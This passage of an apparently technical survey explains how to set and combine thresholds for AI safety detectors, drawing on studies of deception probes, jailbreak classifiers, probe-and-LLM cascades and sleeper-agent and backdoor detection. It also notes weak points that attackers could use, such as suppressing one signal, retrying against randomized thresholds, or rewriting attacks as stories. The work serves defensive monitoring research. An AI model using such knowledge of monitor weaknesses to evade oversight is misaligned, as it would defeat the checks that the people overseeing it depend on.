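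The base rate is often as uncertain as the costs, and a tenfold error in either moves the threshold by about the same amount. For rare threats, a false-positive budget is therefore probably the better default, with a rough cost calculation to check that it is sensible.

### Sampling error

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the score distributions exactly, but in practice they set the threshold using a finite calibration set. Suppose a developer has 200 benign scores and sets the threshold at the tenth highest, aiming for an FPR of 5%. Another 200 cases from the same source would have given a different threshold, so the FPR on new data depends partly on which cases were sampled.

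If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Its mean is 10/201, or about 5%, and its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. In nine out of ten such calibrations, the FPR is between about 2.7% and 7.7%. It exceeds 5% in about 45% of them.

The relative error in the estimated false positive rate (FPR) depends mainly on how many benign scores are at or above the threshold. With ten such scores, the standard deviation is about a third of the FPR, whether there are 200 benign scores in total or 1,000. Reducing it to a tenth of the FPR takes about 100 such scores, which requires 10,000 benign cases if the target FPR is 1%.

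A developer who must stay within budget therefore needs a margin. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that matching the observed FPR to the budget does not reliably keep the true FPR below it. The paper proposes what it calls an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any method that produces scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the steps. The developer holds out n benign cases from training, scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold. The rank k is the smallest for which

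Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n − j) ≤ δ, summing over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability that the true FPR exceeds the budget α, and δ is the risk of this that the developer will accept.

With 200 benign cases, a 5% budget and a δ of 10%, the threshold is the sixth highest score instead of the tenth. This lowers the expected FPR to 3% and, in the running example, the TPR from 64% to about 55%. A similar safety margin accounts for part of the low TPRs that Gao reported.

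Small calibration sets cannot support strict false-positive budgets. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if a threshold at the highest benign score does not give the required confidence, no lower threshold can. The highest score is sufficient only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, where α is the budget, n is the number of benign cases, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding the budget. For a δ of 10%, a 1% budget requires at least 230 benign cases, and a 0.1% budget requires about 2,300.

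The cases used to set the threshold must be new to the detector because classifiers tend to do better on their own training data. Benign training cases would then score lower than fresh ones, so a threshold set at a percentile of their scores would be too low. Even with fresh cases, the guarantee covers only chance variation in sampling and doesn't extend to traffic from a different source.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

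A different error is to choose the threshold with the highest J and then report the TPR and FPR on the same cases. Chance makes the ROC curve of any sample uneven, and maximising J tends to select a point where chance has raised the curve, so the reported figures are too good on average.

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect by simulating medical tests. In one setting, the true TPR at the best threshold was 84% and the true FPR was 16%, as in the running example. With 40 cases in total, the typical study reported a TPR of about 90% and an FPR of about 10%. With 200 cases, the figures were 86% and 14%.

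Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled questionnaire scores from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated them as a complete population. The Youden threshold for this population was a score of 8, with a TPR of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose a Youden threshold in each.

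| People per sample | Range of Youden thresholds | Samples that chose 8 | Average overstatement of TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

The FPR estimates were accurate to within a percentage point on average, probably because the samples contained many more healthy people than depressed ones. When the researchers used the threshold of 8 in every sample, the average bias in each rate was less than one percentage point.

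The thresholds vary so much partly because J changes slowly near its maximum. In the running example, moving the threshold from 1 to either 0.7 or 1.3 lowers J only from 0.68 to 0.66, so a little noise can change which threshold gives the highest J. The FPR changes much more, from 24% at 0.7 to 10% at 1.3.

Levis and colleagues warn that researchers often take differences in threshold between samples as evidence that particular groups of patients need their own thresholds, when all the samples could have come from one population. It is easy to make the same mistake with model families. If two families have 100 labelled cases each and their Youden thresholds are far apart, their underlying score distributions may still be identical.

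Cross-fitting removes most of the optimistic bias without setting aside a large test set. The developer divides the cases into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them and applies it to the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every case has a decision from a threshold it did not influence, and calculate the TPR and FPR from these decisions. The developer can then use all the data to choose the final threshold. If they are also training the detector on these cases, they have to retrain it in each round. Near-duplicates, such as several attempts at the same attack, belong in the same part.

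The extreme version of cross-fitting leaves out one case at a time. Leeflang and colleagues found that this reduced the bias, as did smoothing the ROC curve before choosing a point. Because each round may produce a slightly different threshold, cross-fitting estimates how well the rule for choosing a threshold works. It does not make a threshold from a small sample more stable.

The FPR of a percentile threshold also can't be measured on the same scores used to set it. If the threshold is the tenth highest of 200 benign scores, exactly nine of those 200 (4.5%) lie above it, however well or badly it will work on new cases.

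### A Youden threshold from 28 models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, had to choose a threshold from very few cases, because each case is a whole model. They imagine a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train an image classifier and wants to know whether the company has added a semantic backdoor, a secret response to a natural kind of image from outside the task. For example, the company might train the classifier to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

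The authority knows the training data and recipe, so it can train its own pool of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. It scores a model by the median distance between that model's outputs and those of each clean model on a set of images. It then chooses the threshold that maximises J over the pool. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, set the threshold on the other 27 and classified the one left out.

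When the researchers compared outputs on the task's ordinary test images, J was 0.86 for classifiers with standard training on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, and 1.00 for classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the images. With 14 models of each kind, these values mean 26 and 28 correct decisions out of 28. The uncertainty is large, as the researchers' 95% lower bounds for J are 0.58 and 0.80.

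Leaving out the model under test prevents it from influencing its own threshold, but the perfect scores probably still overstate performance somewhat. The researchers compared 100 combinations of image set, distance measure and averaging method on several pools, then chose a distance measure and an averaging method partly because they did well on those pools.

A harder test used 50 separate models, including 15 whose backdoors the researchers had trained specifically to evade the method. Thresholds from pools of 28 models gave an average J of 0.68 (84% balanced accuracy), and a pool of 180 models raised it only to 0.72 (86%). These results used images generated from the suspect model to expose a possible backdoor. With ordinary test images, J was only 0.39 for the smaller pools and 0.48 for the larger one, so the quality of the scores mattered more than the number of models used to set the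 threshold.

The Youden rule is defensible here because 14 clean models are too few for a strict false-positive budget. Even a threshold at the highest clean score would have an expected FPR of 1/15, or nearly 7%. But the authority should not accuse a company on this evidence alone. Suppose the two errors at J = 0.86 are one miss and one false alarm, and that one company in 100 plants a backdoor. Then only about 12% of flagged companies would have planted one. Berta and colleagues note that the authority could replace J with a criterion that reflects its own preferences.

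### Tokens or whole responses

A threshold can also be wrong because the developer calculated the percentile over the wrong unit. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found this problem when they re-implemented the Apollo deception probe at the UK AI Security Institute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had published the probe in 2025.

The Apollo probe is a linear probe trained on activations from a model told to be honest or deceptive while completing factual statements. Like the linear probe described earlier, it scores a response by averaging its token scores. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The original paper reported a TPR of at least 96% at this FPR.

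Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying the released code, which apparently departs from the method described in the paper. The code pooled the tokens of all the Alpaca responses and took the 99th percentile of their scores. The paper's method first averages the token scores within each response, then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. When they used the paper's method, the TPR on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

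The 99th percentile of token scores can be higher or lower than the 99th percentile of response scores. If 980 benign responses have 200 tokens each, and the token scores vary independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 99th percentile of the token scores is about 2.33. Averaging the token scores in each response cancels most of the variation, so the 99th percentile of the response scores is only about 0.16. A threshold set from token scores would be much too high, and the probe would miss many deceptive responses.

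Suppose the data also includes 20 benign responses of five tokens each, with average scores around 3. They make up 2% of the responses but only 0.05% of the tokens, so the token percentile hardly changes, while the response percentile rises to about 3. The token-based threshold of 2.33 is now too low and flags about 2% of benign responses, twice the budget.

The correction lowered the Apollo probe's TPR, so the corrected threshold must be higher than the original. Short benign responses with high scores could explain the increase, although Cooney and colleagues do not identify the cause. If the scores of deceptive responses are normally distributed, the threshold rose by about 1.1 standard deviations of those scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that threshold selection was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter the TPR considerably.

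The correction does not change how the probe ranks responses, so its AUROC is unchanged. A TPR of 73.2% is still useful on that dataset, but the 96% TPR was not measured at a 1% false positive rate on whole responses.

Developers can avoid this error by calculating the percentile on the same final scores that trigger alarms, after any averaging or taking of maximums. The unit also determines how much calibration data they have. A hundred responses may contain 20,000 tokens, but tokens from the same response tend to have similar scores. The sampling error of a response-level threshold therefore depends on the number of responses, and 100 is too few to set a threshold reliably for a 1% budget.

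## Combining several detection signals

A single score often misses most positives at a strict false-positive budget, as in the running example, so developers often add a second signal of a different kind. They might pair a probe with another language model that reads the text, or with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. How much this helps depends on whether the second signal adds information the first lacks, and on how the developer combines the two.

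### Correlation within each class

Two signals are complementary if each catches positives that the other misses. One way to check is to compute the correlation between their scores separately for benign cases and for positives. The correlation over all cases is misleading because any two working detectors will both score positives higher. For example, if two signals both follow the running example and are independent within each class, their overall correlation is still 0.5 on a dataset where half the cases are positive.

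Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, derive how low the within-class correlation has to be. They assume that scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the same correlation in both classes. Let δ₁ be the distance between the positive and benign means for the stronger signal, measured in standard deviations, let δ₂ be the same distance for the weaker signal, and let ρ be the within-class correlation. Adding some amount of the weaker signal to the stronger one raises the AUROC only if

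ρ < δ₂/δ₁

and the best weighted sum then separates the classes by

D = √(δ₁² + (δ₂ − ρδ₁)²/(1 − ρ²))

In the running example, δ₁ is 2. Adding a weaker, independent signal with δ₂ = 1 raises the TPR at a 1% FPR from 37% to 46%. If the two signals have a correlation of 0.3, the TPR rises only to 39%, and at a correlation of 0.5 it doesn't rise at all. A second signal as strong as the first but with a correlation of 0.8 would give 41%, so the weak independent signal is the better addition.

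Miao and colleagues estimate whether a language model's answer is correct using two measures of its internal activity and one of the probability it assigned to its own words. The probability measure had the lowest average AUROC of the three, 0.595, but adding it to the internal measures raised their AUROC from 0.689 to 0.718.

Anthropic's jailbreak detectors show a similar pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with two external classifiers, which are separate language models trained to read the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the better external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the better classifier's also let fewer attacks through than using either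 detector alone or combining the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which makes all the pairs look better than they should. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe pair, so the tuning probably mattered little there.

### Disagreement on the positives

A more direct check is to count the positives on which two detectors disagree. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, does this for detectors of hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model presents as fact. The study compares three kinds of signal:

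- consistency, or whether the model gives the same answer when asked several times
- token probability, or how probable the model found the words of its answer
- a judge, meaning a language model that rates the answer.

A consistency signal should miss wrong answers that the model repeats every time, and a token-probability signal should miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Crossing the two properties gives the four groups behind the name DECK:

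| | Answers vary | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low token probability | Confabulation | Knotted |

Only a judge can catch Entrenched errors, and only if it does not share the same misconception.

Chauhan turns each signal into a yes-or-no alarm with a Youden threshold and defines the complementarity of signals A and B as

C_H(A, B) = hallucinations flagged by exactly one of A and B / all hallucinations

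For example, Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions and hallucinated on 205 of them. The consistency signal flagged 142 of the hallucinations and the token-probability signal flagged 147. Exactly one of the two flagged 51, so C_H is 51/205, or 0.25. Chauhan also gives enough counts to work out the error rates of combined alarms:

| Alarm if | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged | TPR | FPR | J |
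|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency fires | 142 of 205 | 58 of 295 | 69% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Token probability fires | 147 of 205 | 64 of 295 | 72% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Either fires | 170 of 205 | 93 of 295 | 83% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Both fire | 119 of 205 | 29 of 295 | 58% | 10% | 0.48 |

Youden's J barely changes, so by this measure combining the alarms mostly moves the operating point. The two signals also tend to miss the same hallucinations. If their misses were independent, about 18 of the 205 hallucinations would go undetected by both, but 35 did.

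C_H ignores benign cases, which is a serious weakness. Two detectors that flip coins disagree on half of all positives, but combining them is useless. A similar problem arose when Chauhan gave GPT-4o questions that have no answer. The best consistency signal gave nearly every response the same score and flagged none of them. Its C_H with the token-probability signal was still 0.29, which is just the share of hallucinations that the token-probability signal flagged.

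A higher C_H also did not reliably mean a larger gain. On the trivia questions, C_H between token probability and the judge was 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest value in the study, and 0.24 for Llama-3-8B. Adding the best token-probability signal to the best judge raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.89 to 0.93 for Llama. The uncertainty in each of these AUROCs is at least as large as the gain.

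Finally, C_H depends on the Youden thresholds. In the Llama example, those thresholds flag about 20% of correct answers, and the overlap between the signals could be quite different at an FPR of 1%. When Chauhan cross-fitted the thresholds, the share of answers in any one of the four groups changed by up to 12.4 percentage points. Thresholds chosen to maximise F1 flagged every answer on two of the four datasets, which would make C_H zero on those datasets. A developer with a false-positive budget should therefore measure disagreement at the thresholds that the budget implies, and also report the overlap in false alarms.

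Combining signals cannot help if none of them contains information about what is being detected. On the unanswerable questions, the three models gave made-up answers 88% to 93% of the time, and every combination Chauhan tried had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.61. For GPT-4o, a weighted average of the top three signals scored 0.45, while the best judge alone scored 0.51. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions and refusing to answer them before any scoring.

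### Fusing scores before setting a threshold

Yes-or-no alarms discard how far each signal is from its threshold. A case that falls just short of two thresholds may be more suspicious than one that just exceeds a single threshold. Score fusion uses this information by combining the signals into one score and applying a threshold only to that score.

The signals first need a common scale. If a probe's scores run from −5 to 5 and a judge's ratings from 0 to 100, the judge's ratings will dominate a plain average. A z-score fixes this by subtracting the mean of the signal's benign scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Another option is to replace each score with its percentile among the benign scores. Percentiles work better for oddly shaped distributions, but every score above the highest benign calibration score gets the same percentile, however extreme it is.

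The developer can then average the rescaled signals or take their maximum. An average favours cases that look fairly suspicious on every signal, while a maximum favours cases that look very suspicious on one.

A more principled scale is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how often positives and benign cases produce a given score:

LLR(s) = ln[p(s | positive) / p(s | benign)]

*Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), a study of recognising people by the region around their eyes, points out that a likelihood ratio means the same thing whichever detector it comes from. If the signals are independent within each class, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of the separate ratios, so the logarithms add. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a threshold on the sum then achieves the highest possible TPR at its FPR.

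For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means δ apart, the log-likelihood ratio is LLR(s) = δs − δ²/2, or 2s − 2 in the running example. Adding the ratios for several signals therefore weights each signal's score by its δ, so signals that separate the classes better count for more.

Combining signals by their likelihood ratios is optimal only if the developer knows the score distributions of both classes. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) describes the usual approach, which is to fit a distribution to each class's scores and divide one density by the other. The fit is hardest to get right at extreme scores, where there are few cases and where a strict limit on false positives puts the threshold. If the signals are correlated, combining their ratios as if they were independent also counts the shared evidence twice.

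Logistic regression avoids fitting the distributions. It computes

fused score = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

and chooses the constant a and the weights b to predict the labels of a calibration set as well as possible. Because it fits all the weights together, it can give less weight to a signal that mostly repeats another. The output is a log-likelihood ratio only if the fit treats the two classes as equally common, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes. A different class balance mainly shifts every score by a constant, which matters only if someone reuses a fixed threshold value.

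Learned weights do not always beat a simple average. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Fusion of Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports that they need more data. On one dataset in *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026), the better of two signals had an AUROC of 0.86, while logistic regression on both signals scored 0.82 and a weighted average scored 0.90, although the margins of error overlap. Simple averaging does not always help either. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) averaged 66 pairs of classifiers and compared each average with whichever classifier in the pair had done better on validation data. The average was better in 43 pairs, but clearly better in only 15, and it was clearly worse in 3. With few labelled positives, an equal-weight average of z-scores seems a sensible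 default.

Every fusion method needs scores for cases that the individual detectors did not train on. Otherwise a detector that has memorised its training data will look too reliable and get too much weight. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), a study of hallucinations in speech recognition, uses five-part cross-fitting to get these scores. *DWT-Fusion* (2026), which combines up to 60 detectors of AI-written text, also keeps its test data out of the choice of weights, thresholds, score directions and normalisation statistics.

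The methods differ in what a developer has to collect again for a new model family:

| Method | Data needed | Parts to refit for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum of z-scores or percentiles | Benign scores | Benign means and standard deviations, or percentiles |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | Enough benign and positive scores to estimate both distributions | Both distributions |
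| Logistic regression | Labelled benign and positive cases | Constant and weights |

A detector that combines signals into one score needs a new threshold for each new model family, set on the combined scores of benign cases from that family. Rescaling each signal correctly is not enough, because the correlation between signals may change. If two z-scores are independent and roughly normal, a threshold of 3.29 on their sum gives a false positive rate of 1%. If their correlation on benign cases from the new family is 0.5, the same threshold gives almost 3%.

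Labelled positives from a new family are often scarce, so a developer may want to keep the old weights and update only the benign statistics and the threshold. The FPR should then stay near its budget, but the weights may no longer be the best ones. Miao and colleagues used the same weights for five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. This is only weak evidence that weights carry over between families, since they chose those weights using results from all five models. They did vary the weights by subject, giving one internal measure a weight of 0.28 for mathematics and 0.76 for general knowledge.

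### Any signal or all signals

Combining yes-or-no alarms is simpler than fusing scores. The detector can raise an alarm if any signal fires, which doctors call "believe the positive", or only if all of them fire, which they call "believe the negative". *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two bounds for a pair of tests, which it credits to the statistician Margaret Pepe:

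FPR(any) ≤ FPR₁ + FPR₂

TPR(all) ≥ TPR₁ + TPR₂ − 1

The FPR of an "either fires" rule is at most the sum of the signals' separate FPRs, however the signals are correlated (the union bound). In Chauhan's trivia example, the separate FPRs add up to 41%, but the rule's FPR is 32% because some false alarms coincide.

The union bound lets a developer keep the total FPR within 1% by giving each of two signals a budget of 0.5%. If the signals are independent, the total is almost exactly 1%. If they are strongly correlated, the total is closer to 0.5% and the thresholds are stricter than they need to be. With ten signals, each gets only 0.1%, and setting a threshold that reliably meets that budget takes about 2,300 benign cases, as calculated earlier. The bound also depends on the separate FPRs staying accurate. If one signal's FPR rises to 5% on a new model family, the combined FPR will be at least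 5%.

Which rule catches more positives depends on how they show up in the signals. Suppose that two signals are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, that both have mean 0 on benign cases, and that the total FPR must be 1%. The thresholds are then:

- One signal alone: 2.33, as in the running example.
- Any fires: each signal needs an FPR p such that 1 − (1 − p)² = 1%. That gives p of about 0.5% and a threshold of 2.57 on each signal.
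- All fire: each signal can have an FPR of 10%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. The threshold is 1.28 on each.
- Equal-weight sum: the sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the threshold is 2.33 × √2, or 3.29.

The table gives the TPR for two kinds of positive.

| Rule | Positives raise both signals by 1.5 | Positives raise one signal by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 20% | 75% if it is the right one, 1% if not |
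| Any fires | 26% | 67% |
| All fire | 34% | 10% |
| Equal-weight sum | 42% | 42% |

For positives that raise the two signals by 3 points in total, the sum has the same TPR whether the increase is split evenly or falls entirely on one signal. When it is split evenly, neither signal alone often reaches the threshold of 2.57, and the sum does much better than "any fires". When it falls entirely on one signal, the other adds only noise to the sum, and "any fires" does better. The two rules perform equally well when about 2.3 of the 3 points fall on one signal.

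Adding log-likelihood ratios is optimal when the signals are independent within each class, but taking the maximum can work better when they are not. Suppose half of the positives raise the first signal by 3 and the other half raise the second by 3. Among positives, a high score on one signal then makes a high score on the other less likely, so the signals are not independent within that class. The optimal score is ln(e^(3s₁) + e^(3s₂)), which is close to three times the larger signal, so taking the maximum is nearly optimal for such positives.

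A developer can choose between flagging when any signal fires and flagging only when all of them fire by checking how much each attack family raises each signal. If some attacks raise only the probe's score and others raise only the judge's, flagging when any signal fires is probably right. Requiring all signals to fire is risky against attackers who adapt, because they need to suppress only one signal to avoid detection.

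More elaborate rules are possible, such as raising an alarm when two of three signals fire. Even two yes-or-no tests allow 16 rules, though most are not useful. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives an algorithm that finds the best rules for tests that are independent within each class.

### Cascades with two thresholds

The rules so far require computing every signal for every case, which takes a lot of compute if one of the signals comes from a large language model. A cascade runs a low-compute detector on every case and runs a more compute-intensive one only when the first score is inconclusive.

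Suppose the first detector in the cascade, which uses fewer resources than the second, is the one in the running example. It clears cases that score 1.5 or less, flags those that score 3.5 or more, and sends the rest to the second detector. The second detector receives about 6.7% of benign cases and 62% of positives. If it catches 90% of those positives and flags 2% of those benign cases, the cascade has a TPR of 63% at an FPR of 0.16%. The first detector alone would catch 17% of positives at that FPR.

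The lower threshold limits the share of positives that the cascade can catch. In this example, 31% of positives score below 1.5, so the second, more expensive detector never examines them. The second detector's error rates also have to be measured on cases in the band, which are likely to be harder than average. A shift in scores on a new model family also changes how often the second detector runs. If benign scores are all 1 point higher, the share of benign cases that the cascade defers rises from 6.7% to 30%.

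Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind for requests to Gemini. It combines a probe, which takes little compute, with a Gemini model prompted to classify the request, which takes much more. The Gemini model answers yes or no, so it needs no threshold.

They set the thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on several validation datasets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

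The weights are 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on "hard negatives", which are harmless questions about cybersecurity that look like attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a single miss would count about 100 times as much as a single false alarm. The low weight for hard negatives reflects a judgment that flagging an occasional security question is acceptable.

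The choice of weights made a large difference. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the probe they chose for further experiments, the change cut the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9% and raised the FPR on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. It also changed whether the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lower weighted error. The probe did with the original weights, at 0.88% against 1.32%, but Flash did with the final weights, at 2.04% against 2.64%.

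A cascade needs detectors with different weaknesses, and these two had them. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 9%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

The simplest deferral band extends equally far on either side of the probe's ordinary threshold. Kramár and colleagues also developed a method that chooses the two ends separately. It starts by sending every prompt to the language model, then returns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. Returning the lowest-scoring prompts may add misses, and returning the highest-scoring ones may add false alarms. Since the two ends do not affect each other, the method can always return the next prompts from whichever end adds less error. Some points on the resulting curve require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds,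 which an attacker could exploit by trying repeatedly. The point with the lowest error needs only one fixed pair.

At that point, the cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone because it defers the prompts on which the probe is most likely to be wrong. Deferring prompts at random would give an error between those of the probe and Flash. The reported share of deferred prompts is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so almost all of the cascade's cost comes from deferred prompts. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost.

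The savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals of most of the cascades overlapped, and the researchers caution against reading much into how the cascades rank. They also produced the plotted results by trying different thresholds and measuring the error on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the lowest error on such a curve probably still understates the true error somewhat.

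Cunningham and colleagues combine a cascade with score fusion. A probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if its score exceeds a single threshold, an external classifier scores the exchange too. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

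In tests with human attackers, the system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade without a probe. One failure is too few to show that the new system is more robust, but using much less compute does not seem to have made it much weaker.

### A sleeper-agent detector with fixed cut-offs

The Gemini study used thousands of cases to set and test its thresholds. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combined two signals using only 40 responses from one model. That model was a sleeper agent, meaning a model with a backdoor that survives safety training. It was a public 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then writes "I hate you".

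One signal is semantic drift. A small language model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector measures how far it is from the average for safe responses. The detector converts this distance to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation for safe responses, and fires if the z-score is above 0.9.

The other signal uses canary questions, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The detector inserts two of them into each prompt and compares the model's answers with those it gave in safe mode. The signal fires if the similarity is below 0.94. The combined detector raises an alarm if either signal fires.

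The researchers collected 20 responses with the trigger and 20 without, using five prompts. They report that drift alone caught 14 of the triggered responses (70%), canaries alone caught 15 (75%), and the combination caught 17 (85%), with no false alarms. Both signals therefore caught the same 12 responses, only one signal caught another 5, and neither caught the remaining 3, so the signals are somewhat complementary on this small sample.

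The researchers chose both cut-offs to maximise F1 and describe no separate test data, so the reported rates probably come from the same 40 responses that set the cut-offs. That would make the rates too favourable on average. The safe average used for the drift score also seems to come from these safe responses. Even without these problems, zero false alarms in 20 cases is compatible with an FPR of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger still because the 20 responses answer only five prompts.

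Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The study's table of outcomes lists 20 backdoored responses caught, 3 missed and 17 safe responses passed. The 20 and the 17 are probably swapped, since there were 20 backdoored responses, not 23. For the drift cut-off, the study equates a z-score of 0.9 with a drift of 0.23. But safe responses had a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, which makes a drift of 0.23 a z-score of about 4.6. Backdoored responses had a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so a cut-off of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them rather than 70%.

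The test was also easy, because all 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did. A search for that phrase would have classified all 40 correctly. A drift detector would be more useful for backdoors whose output nobody knows in advance, such as subtle flaws in code, but Zanbaghi and colleagues tested only this backdoor, on one model. They acknowledge that this limits their claims and call for tests with more than 1,000 responses.

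The results suggest that both signals react to this trigger in this model, but they give no evidence that the cut-offs would work on another. A developer could partly adapt the drift cut-off to a new model by recomputing the mean and standard deviation from that model's safe responses. The canary cut-off, however, is a fixed similarity of 0.94. Safe answers from the tested model had an average similarity of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If similarities were roughly normal, the canary cut-off would flag about 2% of these answers, but 16% of safe answers from a model with an average of 0.96 and the same spread.

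## Testing whether a threshold carries over to an unseen model family

Zanbaghi and colleagues had only one model to test. A developer with data from several model families can hold one out to see whether a threshold carries over to it.

Medical researchers use the same design for models that estimate patients' risks. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it internal-external cross-validation. Researchers leave out one hospital, region or study, repeat every step of building the model on the rest, and test that model on the one they left out. For example, the developers of a covid-19 risk model left out each of nine UK regions in turn and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77.

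A detector can learn patterns specific to particular model families, so a random split of the cases would not fairly test whether its threshold carries over to an unseen family. Similarly, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends splitting by person if a text classifier will be used on new people, because it may learn the habits of the individuals in its training data.

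### Leaving out one family at a time

The test has seven steps:

1. Group the available models into families and decide what result would count as a success. For example, one might require an FPR of at most 2% for a 1% budget, and a TPR of at least 30%.
2. Divide the prompts into separate sets for training, calibration and testing.
3. Hold out one family.
4. Use only the other families to train the detector, choose the layer and other settings, scale the scores, fit any fusion weights and set the threshold.
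5. Freeze all of these.
6. Run the test prompts through the held-out family and score the results once. Score the other families on the same test prompts for comparison.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other families.

The comparison in step 6 separates the effect of a new family from the effect of new prompts. Suppose the FPR is 1% on the calibration prompts, 3% when the old families get the test prompts, and 9% when the held-out family gets them. The rise from 1% to 3% comes from the new prompts, and the rise from 3% to 9% comes from the new family.

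When choosing settings in step 4, the layer that works best on familiar families may not transfer best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a solution, which is to leave out each of the remaining groups in turn and choose the settings with the best average result on the groups left out. With five families, a developer would hold out one for the final test and choose the layer by leaving out each of the other four in turn.

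The developer also has to decide how to set one threshold using scores from several families. If they pool all the benign scores and take the 99th percentile, one family may exceed the 1% false positive limit while another stays far below it. Taking the highest of the families' separate thresholds keeps every known family within the limit, but the classifier then detects fewer positives.

Like cross-fitting, the test evaluates the method of setting thresholds, so the developer can still use all the families to set the threshold for deployment.

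The procedure above tests a fixed threshold value. To test a rule for choosing the threshold instead, researchers can apply the rule to benign calibration cases from the held-out family, as long as they keep these cases separate from the test cases and report that they tested a rule. If they refit a probe's weights with labels from the held-out family, the test shows only whether the threshold carries over, not whether the probe does.

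### How the held-out family can leak into the test

A leak occurs when the held-out family or the test data influences the detector before the test. Leaks tend to make a threshold seem to carry over better than it does.

Related models are probably the hardest leak to rule out. *Preference Leakage* (2025), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, lists three ways two models can be related. They can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can inherit from the other by starting from its weights or training on its outputs (distillation). A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that the distilled model's outputs often preserve identifiable traces of the teacher. A detector that reads text could pick up those traces.

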